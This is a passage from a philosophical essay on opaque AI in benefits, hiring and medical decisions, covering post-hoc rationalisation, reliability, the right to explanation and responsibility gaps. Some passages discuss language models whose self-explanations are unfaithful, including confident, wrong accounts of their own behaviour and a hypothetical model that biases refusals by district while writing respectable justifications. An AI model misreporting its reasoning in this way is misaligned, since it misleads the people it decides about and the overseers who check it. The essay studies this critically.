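The philosophers John Zerilli and Cameron Buckner have used findings like these to defend opaque AI, Zerilli partly in work with colleagues. Peters calls their reasoning the equal-opacity argument. People often do not know what produced their decisions and make up reasons afterwards, which others generally accept, even in serious matters. A program that explains an opaque model is in much the same position, because it has to infer the causes from outside. They therefore argue that demanding a full and accurate causal account from machines alone would be a double standard. Zerilli proposes that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict a system's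 outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions.

The argument raises doubts about the comparison between the caseworker and the model. Suppose she had read the file herself and cited the walk to the shop as her reason. She may have decided because the man's handwriting annoyed her, and noticed the shop only when she needed something to write in the letter, and she and the man might never know.

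### How giving a reason can change later decisions

Peters replies that the photograph experiment leaves out what people do next. In a follow-up, participants chose again between the same faces, and those who had received the wrong photograph kept choosing the face they had given reasons for. Strandberg and colleagues found something similar with political opinions. They asked people to rate a policy statement, then misled some into thinking they had supported the opposite view. Many did not notice and explained why they held that opposite view. A week later the change of opinion had persisted, especially among those who had given reasons.

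According to Peters, this is because giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter may say she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then treats the next applicant's lack of experience as unimportant, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent. Because people expect such criticism, they tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have given. A reason that was false when the recruiter gave it can therefore become a true account of how she decides. LIME, however, could cite new jobs in its explanations of the bank's model for years without changing how the model scores people.

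This helps the next applicant more than the first. If the caseworker really refused the first applicant because of his handwriting, her later consistency does not change that, and Peters does not claim otherwise. His evidence that people usually live up to their stated reasons is also rather weak. He argues that accusations of inconsistency are uncommon, but refused applicants seldom see anyone else's file, so a caseworker could be inconsistent for years without anyone knowing enough to complain.

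Peters adds that human intuitions are sometimes opaque because people have forgotten the reasons behind them. A doctor may have learned explicit grounds for a diagnosis as a student, used them until they became habit, and then forgotten them. Her quick judgement would still depend on reasons that she and her teachers once examined. The nurse's hunch about her patient might have had a similar history. But people absorb prejudices in the same way, as Peters acknowledges, so an intuition isn't necessarily trustworthy just because it comes from professional training.

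Jocelyn Maclure's reply to the equal-opacity argument relies less on individual self-control. In Peters's summary, Maclure holds that institutions subject human decisions to norms and checks that can make up for the limits of any one mind. A tribunal can ask whether the man's walk to the shop justifies the refusal, and overturn the caseworker's decision if it does not, without knowing whether she disliked his handwriting. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that in critical fields others can test what people say against documents and other direct evidence, while researchers often use AI models' reasoning text without any such check.

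Institutions can also check machines, in one respect more easily than they can check people. An auditor can run the same file through a model 30 times, then change only the postcode and run it another 30 times. A caseworker would remember the file, so the auditor would have to send matched files to many caseworkers and compare the averages, which would reveal little about why one of them refused one man. Barez and colleagues also point out that people may inspect a model's internal states, whereas law and morality protect human thoughts from arbitrary inspection. So even if people and machines start out equally opaque, that is a poor reason to demand less of machines when a bank, for example, can easily test whether a postcode changed a refusal.

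### Training a model to keep to its reasons

Peters is thinking of an explanation program separate from the model that decides. A language model can produce both the decision and the explanation, so training might make the two consistent.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train two small models to explain their decisions faithfully. They inserted a word or phrase into a prompt and checked whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. For example, a prompt might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and a faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. The training program rewarded the model if the insertion changed the decision and the explanation mentioned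 it, or if neither happened.

The measure of success was the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's decision and whether the model mentioned it. This rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. If half of the insertions changed the decision, a model would score about 0.66 by mentioning 83 per cent of those and 17 per cent of the rest. However, the skill mostly did not transfer from one kind of influence to another. After training on random insertions, one of the two models gained a slight ability to disclose the influence of a user's opinion, and the other gained none.

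Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the narrower task of predicting whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. They then tested the models on a task the training had not covered, in which a user described a personal dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong. The model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. A much larger Qwen model answered no every time before training, and afterwards it answered yes in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

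These gains do not seem to come from introspection, because a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The team also trained models to explain their behaviour in full. These explanations helped weaker models predict what an edit would do, but the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled stronger models.

This kind of training partly answers Peters's point. In the experiment by Cheah and colleagues, a model can earn its reward either by mentioning a word that influenced it or by no longer being influenced by words it does not mention. In the second case, its decisions change to fit its explanations, which is roughly what Peters says people do. But the pressure comes from the training program and stops when training ends. A caseworker who gives the man a reason is still bound by it when she decides his neighbour's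 claim, whereas the model's letter, like a chatbot's apology, does not by itself affect the next case.

Engineers could keep a record of the reasons in past letters, give the relevant ones to the model with each new claim, and block decisions that conflict with them. The office would then have something like the self-regulation that Peters describes, though this would depend partly on the people who maintain the record. Peters compares only one human with one AI system and leaves such mixed arrangements aside. He also expects that forcing a complex model to follow its simple explanations would make it less accurate, if its accuracy comes from its complexity. A model that always marked down people from Northside, and always disclosed it, would be consistent and faithful, but its decisions would still lack a good reason.

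Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to assess, rather than a report of how the model reached its output. The caseworker could then ask whether the walk to the shop justifies a refusal, however the letter was produced. If she decided it did, the reason would become hers, and the man could hold her to it. But they warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the model singles out claimants from one district and writes a respectable argument against each of them. A caseworker who checked the arguments one at a time might approve every refusal and never notice that the claimants all came from the same district.

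## Whether reliability can take the place of reasons

The benefits office could tell the man with the spinal condition about its model's record instead of explaining the model. The caseworker might say, "We don't know why your claim scored 0.31, but the model decides 98 claims in 100 correctly, and my colleagues and I manage only 94." Several philosophers think this kind of answer is good enough. If they are right, premise (2) matters less than it seems, because an office could make up for a missing explanation by testing its model well.

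### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex London argues from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors relied on evidence that patients who took the drugs did better. Relying on explanations has sometimes done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

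*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reports London's conclusion that doctors should not put explanations ahead of accuracy where "our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". A less accurate system misses more diseases and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

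One difficulty is that a model can be accurate about the wrong question. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used these predictions to decide whom to send home would have turned away some of the patients who most needed treatment.

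Benefits decisions also have to be tested differently from drugs. In a drug trial, researchers can see whether patients recover, whatever theory they hold. Nobody can observe a man's entitlement to a benefit in the same way, because it depends on what the rules say about someone in his condition. To learn that its model errs in 2% of cases, the office would need careful reviewers to decide a sample of claims on their merits and compare their conclusions with the model's scores. Comparing the scores with the office's old decisions would only show how well the model imitates caseworkers, who are themselves wrong 6% of the time. So the office still needs some reasoned judgement, although it may not need a reasoned judgement about this particular man.

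### A clairvoyant and a chicken-sexer

In the theory of knowledge, *reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medical AI. They write, in a passage that Buijsman quotes, that their answer to opacity "makes no attempts to solve it". In their view, a doctor can trust the dose of chemotherapy that an opaque system recommends if the system is reliable.

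Reliability here means more than a high score on a test. Durán's later work also considers evidence about how people specified, coded and maintained the algorithm, and about whether it fits what experts know. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

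Laurence BonJour proposed a well-known counterexample to reliabilism in 1980. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable under certain conditions, but he has no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought this belief irrational, since from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Alvin Goldman, the leading reliabilist, replied that Norman ought to have realised that people don't have such powers. If so, reliabilists could explain why the belief seems irrational without giving up their theory.

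The example of the chicken-sexer seems to support the view that reliability can take the place of reasons. Hatcheries employ people to separate male chicks from female ones, and in the philosophers' version of the story they do this very accurately without being able to say how. Some sexers in the story think they go by sight when they actually go by smell. Few people would deny that an experienced sexer knows which chicks are male.

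The caseworker is more like the hatchery's manager than either of these experts, because she relies on a mysterious ability that she doesn't have herself. Suppose the manager's records show that 98 of every 100 chicks grew up to be the sex the sexer said. The manager then has a good reason to believe the sexer's next verdict, and can state it. Even Sellars, who required people to know that their own reports were dependable, could accept this. A caseworker with no evidence of how reliable her AI model is would be in a position like Norman's, but good test results would put her in the manager's.

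Maya Krishnan is therefore right that an output can justify a belief without an explanation, which is the first of several claims Buijsman attributes to her. It is less clear which belief the output justifies. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 claimants are entitled to the benefit, and that the model is wrong for 2% of those who are entitled and 2% of those who aren't. It will refuse 190 people who are entitled and 490 who aren't, so 28% of its refusals will be wrong. Telling a refused claimant that the model is right 98% of the time would then badly mislead him about his chances on appeal. The caseworkers would still do worse, since with an error rate of 6%, more than half of their refusals would be wrong.

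The model may also be less reliable on claims like his. If 300 of the 10,000 claimants have conditions that vary from day to day, the model could be wrong about 45 of them, or 15%, and still have an overall error rate of 2%. Every case belongs to many classes, and a process can be reliable in one and unreliable in another, which philosophers call the generality problem. The man belongs to the classes of all claimants, people with back trouble, and people who can walk to the shop one day in five. To know which class matters, the office needs some idea of what causes the model's errors, and that is harder to find out when the model is opaque.

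### Detecting discrimination from results

Krishnan also denies that people need explanations to detect discrimination. An office can compare how often its model refuses men and women, or Black and White claimants, and correct it if the figures are unfair, all without understanding the model's calculations.

Statistics about a model's decisions may not show whether it is unfair. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital that aims to treat the sickest patients first turns away Black patients four times as often as White patients. If the White patients really are sicker, the policy may be working as intended. But perhaps doctors more often miss the illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same either way, so someone has to examine the patients to find out.

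This partly supports Krishnan, because examining patients is different from looking inside a model. Auditors can also change an applicant's recorded race and run the file again. But April, whom the hiring system ranked last, would learn little from the company's overall figures, since a system can treat groups equally on average and still disadvantage a few people because of their race.

### Believing an output and imposing it

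Even if the caseworker is justified in believing that the man is probably ineligible, she still has to decide whether she may refuse him on that basis. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) make this objection to Durán and Jongsma in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Evidence that an output is true can inform a decision, but justifying the decision requires moral considerations. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts when a patient will die. A doctor may have every reason to believe the prediction, yet it may be wrong for her to tell a patient who doesn't want to know.

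The gap is wider in criminal law. In a case adapted from the legal scholar Charles Nesson, a film shows 98 of 100 prisoners attacking a guard while the other two stand aside. Nobody can tell from the film which two stood aside. Anyone would be right to believe that a given prisoner probably took part, and a new guard would be sensible to keep his distance. But most people think it would be wrong to convict a prisoner on this evidence alone. If it were enough to convict one, it would be enough to convict all 100, including the two who did nothing.

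The model's score is better evidence than the film because the model would probably have scored the claimant higher if he had reported being unable to walk, whereas the film would be the same whether or not this prisoner attacked the guard. In this respect the model is like a witness who is usually right but won't answer questions.

Defenders of reliability can point out that statistical evidence already decides cases. Juries convict people on DNA matches, whose strength is a matter of probability. But a defendant can ask how the laboratory handled the sample, have another laboratory test it, and argue that his DNA got there innocently. This suggests that the real problem with refusing the man because of his score is that he can do so little to dispute it.

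### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues accept that reliability is not enough, but still think nobody needs to examine the model's inner workings. They argue that people affected by a decision have a claim to a justification, which requires normative reasons, the considerations that really favour the decision. A justification doesn't require the decision's motivating reasons, which an opaque system can't provide anyway.

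Their main comparison is with appeal courts. An American appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made a legal error and whether the stated reasons are sound. She doesn't try to discover whether, say, a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor was really moved by sympathy for the police.

Babic and colleagues then imagine Tom, who needs a kidney and learns that an opaque system has put him low in the queue. A good justification would compare his need, his chances of a successful transplant and his likely years of life with those of other patients, and would give no weight to his race. People would have to provide this justification, because Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate moral reasoning. In an extreme version, the first 50 places go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50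 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom, who is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, although they note that some people might defend it if it came from a fair lottery.

The comparison with the appeal court overlooks the fact that the trial judge gave reasons, which the appeal judge can test, whereas the kidney system has given none. Someone at the hospital could work through Tom's need and prospects and conclude that 57th is the right place for him, but that would be their own judgement, which Tom could dispute. Alternatively, the hospital could tell him that the system saves more lives overall than any other. This may justify using the system, but Tom still can't tell whether it has made a mistake about him.

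Another of their examples counts against them. To show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it, they imagine a transparent and otherwise fair organ allocation system that marks people down for driving a red sports car. People who learned this would rightly trust the system less, but they could learn it only because the system was transparent. In an opaque system the penalty might remain for years while staff wrote each patient a respectable justification based on medical need, just as the judge who tossed a coin produced sound reasons for her ruling. Babic and colleagues accept that what produced a decision is sometimes relevant, since they allow that it would matter if a trial judge had taken a bribe.

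Still, they show that people who are refused rarely want a full account of a model's calculations. Tom wants to know whether his place is right and whether anything improper put him there. He could get good answers to both questions without anyone tracing the system's calculations.

### Information to act on

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanation on what explanations allow people to do. Vredenburgh starts with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest, try and execute without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know, show that the court has misapplied them, or argue that they should be different. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things *informed self-advocacy*. People need it most in institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically avoid, such as courts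 and benefits offices.

For Vredenburgh, this interest supports a right only if it is important and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden is tolerable. The burden is tolerable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.

She asks for a fairly modest explanation. An office must state the relevant rule in general terms and the main reasons for it, and tell people what they can do to meet it. It should also provide free experts to help them use this information. It usually need not reveal the motivating reasons behind each decision, and here she agrees with Babic and colleagues.

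An Australian system for detecting welfare debts shows why the general rule can be enough. It divided people's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The system would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and conclude that she had been overpaid benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing more about how the system had handled their files.

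A piece of evidence without an explanation would often be less useful. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and was rejected for all of them after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because of Kyle's bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father and would not have known what the score meant or that there was anything to complain about.

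One objection to a right to explanation is that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the office replaces the model with caseworkers who make three times as many mistakes, some people will lose money they are entitled to. Under Vredenburgh's own test, they could reasonably object to losing money so that others can have explanations. She accepts that the drawbacks of banning complex systems everywhere would be too great. But when the stakes are high and a procedure distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule it out if it is opaque and gives people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. For procedures that distribute other benefits, she allows rougher explanations.

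Explanations may have value even when nothing can change the decision. *What we informationally owe each other* distinguishes practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, which concerns how people evaluate their situation. A man with no grounds for appeal may still want to know whether he was treated unjustly or doesn't qualify.

### Authority and consideration

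Seth Lazar, as Buijsman summarises him, argues that AI systems create new relations of power and strengthen old ones. He holds that in a democracy those who exercise power must have the authority to do so and must use proper procedures, and that good results don't make up for a lack of either. For example, a stranger who broke into the benefits office and decided every claim correctly would still have no right to decide them.

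A parliament could vote to let the office use an opaque model, after publishing its purpose, its error rates and its results for different groups. This would remove much of Lazar's worry about the system as a whole. Individual decisions would still be a problem, because parliament also passed the rule about walking fifty metres, and nobody can show the claimant that the model applied that rule to him. To avoid this problem, parliament would have to make the score itself the test of eligibility, which few voters would be likely to accept.

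*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) also argues that deciders have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern how deciders handle evidence and others how they act on it, and using an automated system can violate both. If the model never received the letter from the man's consultant, for example, and the caseworker went by the score, nobody considered the letter. Grant, Behrends and Basl treat such violations as a weighty consideration against opaque systems, but one that others could outweigh.

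Human deciders often fail to consider people properly too. A caseworker with 60 files to close by Friday may skim the form and never open the letter. She still has a duty to consider each claim properly, but her failure to do so weakens the case for preferring her to the model. If claimants get only four careless minutes each, they lose little consideration when the model takes over, and fewer of them get the wrong decision. The case for human deciders is much stronger where they do read the files, or where an office could realistically give them time to.

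### Someone to bear the weight

All these arguments would lose some of their force if models were perfectly explainable. The objection in Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) would remain, even if human experts also agreed with every output. Susienka argues that judges, doctors and others whose roles give them duties to particular people must endorse any decision that changes someone's life as their own, and face what it will mean for that person. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Without it, the person affected doesn't get what Stephen Darwall named *recognition respect*, the respect due to anyone for being a person. People who keep handing over hard decisions also become less able to make them and less inclined to ask whether the rules are fair.

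Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics. She says a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him in a few respects. But she goes too far in adding that probability tells us nothing about an individual. A patient who learns that 90% of people with her condition recover has learned something about her own prospects. Caseworkers generalise too. A caseworker who infers that a man can walk fifty metres because he walks to the shop is relying on what is usually true of people who do that. Unlike a fixed model, though, a caseworker can hear something about the man that nobody thought to put on the form and decide whether it makes a difference.

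Many human deciders bear no moral weight at all, and some refuse claims all day without being troubled by it. Susienka would say, fairly, that this reflects badly on them, but the claimant may care more about whether they get his claim right. A man who loses his home after a mistaken refusal is unlikely to find much comfort in the caseworker's distress. Susienka concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who expect prejudice from human judges may prefer it. Her argument is therefore a better reason to offer people a human decision than to force one on them.

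Susienka does think that people have a right to a human decision when enough is at stake, and would let the public decide which cases qualify. This right is different from the right to explanation. A jury trial satisfies it even though the jury doesn't explain its verdict, and a published points system can explain a decision to a claimant without a human having made it. Susienka cites John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq as advocates of a right to a human decision, but in the article she cites, Huq is sceptical of that right and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better.

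### Two errors in a hundred, or six

Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a year, half from people who are entitled to the benefit and half from people who aren't. The caseworkers are wrong about 6% of each group, and the model is wrong about 2% of each.

The office could also divide the work between the model and its caseworkers. Buijsman describes an insurance company, an example he takes from John Zerilli and colleagues, where an AI system pays claims that score high enough and employees assess the rest without its help. If the office did this, the model would award 5,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. The caseworkers would decide the other 5,000 claims, 100 from people who are entitled and 4,900 from people who are not.

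| Who decides | Wrong refusals | Wrong awards | All errors | Can someone give reasons for each refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 300 | 300 | 600 | Yes |
| Model | 100 | 100 | 200 | No |
| Model awards, caseworkers decide the rest | 6 | 394 | 400 | Yes |

If these are the only facts that matter, London's argument favours the model, since the model makes 400 fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. But he limits his conclusion to areas where causal knowledge is lacking, and the office knows its own rules. Durán and Jongsma would want to know more about how the contractor built and tested the model before calling it reliable. Krishnan would want the refusal rates for different groups. Babic and colleagues could accept the model if people at the office could justify the pattern of awards and, when asked, an individual refusal.

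Vredenburgh would probably reject the model here, because a disability benefit is an entitlement and the stakes are high. She could accept a published points system, even one that made more mistakes than the model. Such a system would not satisfy Susienka, who would want a caseworker to decide, at least for claimants who preferred one. Lazar's argument also counts against the model unless the office can show that each refusal follows from the law. For Grant and colleagues, the lack of consideration is a serious drawback of the model, but they could accept that 200 fewer wrong refusals might outweigh it.

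Appeals complicate the comparison. Buijsman argues that explanations help people correct mistakes, so even someone who cares only about results should value them. Suppose that, without reasons to dispute, only 10 of the 100 people whom the model wrongly refused win on appeal. That leaves 90 wrong refusals. For the caseworkers to do as well, appeals would have to reverse 210 of their 300 wrong refusals, or 70%. This seems a lot to expect, since many people with good grounds never appeal. If the model is three times as accurate, explanations alone probably won't make up for the caseworkers' extra mistakes.

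Dividing the work does better because it leaves the fewest people wrongly refused, and because a caseworker has examined the file of everyone who is refused. The figure of 6 is too optimistic, since the 100 entitled people whom the model fails to award are likely to be the hard cases. Even if the caseworkers were wrong about half of them, though, they would refuse 50, compared with the model's 100. But dividing the work also produces 394 wrong awards, more than either of the other arrangements.

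The caseworkers would also have to stay independent, which is difficult when they know that the model didn't award any of the claims they receive. Since 98% of those claims would be from people who aren't entitled, the caseworkers might soon learn to refuse everything. The office could counter this by mixing in some claims that the model would have awarded, without telling the caseworkers which ones.

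Buijsman also describes a medical system that suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand, so they can explain it without mentioning the AI. This approach is more promising for decisions that can't be divided as benefits claims can. The benefits office can let a model make awards by itself because a claimant who gets the money has no complaint, and the cost of a wrong award is spread over all taxpayers. A parole board has no such harmless option, because a prisoner who is kept in jail can demand reasons, and so can anyone he attacks after being released.

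## Whether opacity leaves nobody morally responsible

Every way of deciding claims denies some people benefits they are entitled to. Suppose the man with the spinal condition is one of them. His score of 0.31 was a mistake, and by the time a tribunal corrects it he has lost his flat. He may get his arrears, and perhaps an explanation, but he also wants to know who is to blame. The contractor's engineers never saw his claim, the manager who bought the model had never heard of him, and the caseworker could not tell that the score was wrong.

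If none of them is to blame although someone ought to be, there is a responsibility gap. Such a gap would cast doubt on premise (4), that a person can still answer, because someone who neither controlled a decision nor knew what was wrong with it seems a poor choice to answer for it.

### Control and knowledge

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily. An act is involuntary if it is forced, as when a wind carries someone off, or done in ignorance of the circumstances, as when someone gives a sick man a drink to save him and it kills him. But he did not excuse all ignorance. He approved of laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober.

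Most philosophers still accept some version of two conditions for moral responsibility. The *control condition* requires that a person had enough control over what happened. The *knowledge condition* requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) adds that neither ignorance nor lack of control excuses people who brought it on themselves. For example, not knowing about a patient's allergy does not excuse a surgeon who never opened the patient's notes.

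Philosophers disagree about how much control a person needs to be morally responsible. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose Jones decides to shoot someone. Unknown to him, a scientist has put a device in his brain that would have made him shoot if he had wavered. He doesn't waver, so the device does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting, yet he seems fully to blame.

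John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that responsibility requires only what they call guidance control. Roughly, the act must come from the person's own way of deciding, which must respond to reasons. A caseworker who reads the file and refuses the claim has guidance control if a good enough reason, such as the physiotherapist's diary, would have led her to award it.

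### The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow

Matthias's argument of 2004 runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control and predict it well enough.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so nobody can control or predict them well enough.
3. So no person is responsible for what these machines do.
4. The machines are not responsible either.
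5. So when such a machine does harm for which someone ought to be responsible, there is a gap.

Matthias thought society must either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Step (2) does not describe the benefits office's model. Its engineers froze the settings before the office used it, so anyone can run it to find out how it will score a claim. Step (1) is also too strong. Nobody can predict what a dog will do if a man lets it off its lead in a playground, and that is a reason to blame him. One of Matthias's own examples also counts against step (1). He imagines a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely but have taken much less care over false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. The designers cannot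 predict which healthy patient will get a false alarm, but they chose which kind of mistake to guard against.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft bombing a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it did not choose this target. Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it. He argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so armies should not use such weapons.

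Sparrow considers whether the officer could be responsible for the risk, as he might be for a shell that lands off target. He thinks this becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. But an officer who knows that the aircraft sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and sends it anyway, has taken a risk with their lives. Whether he is to blame depends on how large the risk was, what he knew about it and what else he could have done.

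### What opacity hides

Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies.

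Nothing stopped the radiologist from recommending a biopsy, so he had control in the ordinary sense. But he didn't know that the system was wrong in this case. If he could have seen, for example, that it had mistaken the tumour's edge for scar tissue, he might have trusted his own judgement. Opacity therefore mainly makes it harder to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility.

Opacity also makes control less useful. The caseworker may be willing to respond to reasons, but if she receives only a score, she can't take the consultant's letter or the physiotherapist's diary into account. She may be able to stop any refusal without being able to tell which ones she should stop.

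### A thousand wrong refusals

Suppose the model decides 50,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them. Nobody can say in advance which claimants will suffer, but the expected total is easy to calculate: 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(50,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 31, so the total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. When the manager signs the contract, she can be practically certain that the model will wrongly refuse hundreds of claims.

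Not knowing which people the model will harm does not excuse the manager. Someone who poisons one bottle in fifty at a bottling plant doesn't know who will drink the poison, but the deaths are still foreseeable. The manager meets the knowledge condition for the total harm, and she meets the control condition because she could have refused to use the model.

But she may have a justification. If her caseworkers used to wrongly refuse 3,000 people a year, adopting the model was probably the right decision, and knowing that it would still wrong 1,000 does not make her blameworthy. She can tell those 1,000 that she chose the arrangement under which any claimant was least likely to be wronged, even though some of them would have got their money from a caseworker.

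Lang and colleagues discuss a more general version of this defence. A buyer may let a factory deliver up to 2.5% defective goods, and if an AI system diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time, its remaining errors might fall within a similar standard. Some people conclude that nobody has done wrong, so there is no responsibility gap to fill. The office's 2% would meet that standard. But an error rate is acceptable only if reducing it further would be too burdensome, and that depends on what else the office could do.

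Suppose that 3,000 of the 50,000 claims come from people whose conditions vary from day to day, and that the model wrongly refuses 450 of these, while caseworkers would wrongly refuse 180. Sending all 3,000 to caseworkers would reduce total wrong refusals from 1,000 to 730. If the manager learns this in March, has the resources for the extra work and does nothing, she is to blame for about 270 wrong refusals a year, even though the model is still better than the old system.

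She might not have learned of the pattern, and opacity gives her some excuse because it makes such patterns harder to find. But the office can have reviewers recheck a sample of claims and then compare error rates for different conditions, all without understanding the model. If she never asked for that comparison, she should have known about the pattern.

Even if the manager does everything she reasonably can, the model still wrongly refuses 550 people, and the caseworkers wrongly refuse 180. It is not obvious that each of the model's 550 mistakes is a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) sets out a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a gap if something that is only minimally an agent does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been. The test explains why a storm that destroys a house leaves no gap,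 since a storm is not an agent at all.

A caseworker who overlooked the consultant's letter would be to blame for the refusal, but one who read everything carefully and was misled by an ambiguous form would not. So by Himmelreich's test, the only responsibility gaps among the 550 cases are those in which the model made a mistake that would have been careless in a person. As long as the model is opaque, the man may be unable to find out whether his case is one of them.

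Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, whom Da Silva also discusses, see a gap even when some people are responsible, if they are less responsible than the harm seems to call for. A manager who put off a routine check for a few months may deserve a reprimand, but that may seem very little to several hundred people who could not pay their rent.

### Who could have prevented it

Some recent work defines a gap mathematically. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they had an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. They consider agents who each act once, in a fixed order, and know what the earlier ones have done. If γ is the condition that ought to hold and vᵢ is the action of agent i, then agent i is responsible when

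Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ.

In words, agent i is responsible if the condition γ has failed (¬γ) but, given what the earlier agents did, i had an action (∃vᵢ) that would have secured γ whatever the later agents did (∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ). The responsibility gap is the set of all combinations of actions in which γ fails and no agent is responsible under this definition.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with factories beside a river, where 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish. If factory A has 20 kg, factory B has 10 kg and both dump it, only A is responsible, because only A could have saved the fish. Now suppose both have 20 kg and A dumps first. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, since B might have dumped its own 20 kg. By B's turn, A has already dumped enough to kill the fish, so neither factory is responsible.

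The benefits office could end up in the same position. Suppose the man is entitled to the benefit and two decisions affect his claim. The developer decides whether to correct a flaw that lowers the scores of people with back trouble, and the agency that runs the office then sets the cutoff. Leaving the flaw in is enough to get him refused, and so is setting the cutoff too high. The caseworker has no choice to make because she sends whatever letter the system produces.

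| Developer | Agency | Result | Who could have guaranteed an award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the flaw | Correct cutoff | Award | (no harm done) |
| Corrects the flaw | Cutoff too high | Refusal | Agency |
| Leaves the flaw | Correct cutoff | Refusal | Nobody |
| Leaves the flaw | Cutoff too high | Refusal | Nobody |

The third row looks wrong. The agency did its job and the developer didn't, so most people would blame the developer. Under the strict definition, the developer escapes responsibility only because the agency might have made a mistake. Jiang and Naumov mention other researchers who use a weaker test, under which someone is responsible if they failed to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. The developer is responsible by that test. Frankfurt's case of Jones also counts against requiring that a responsible person could have prevented the outcome. So at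 least some of the gaps found under the strict definition result from the definition itself.

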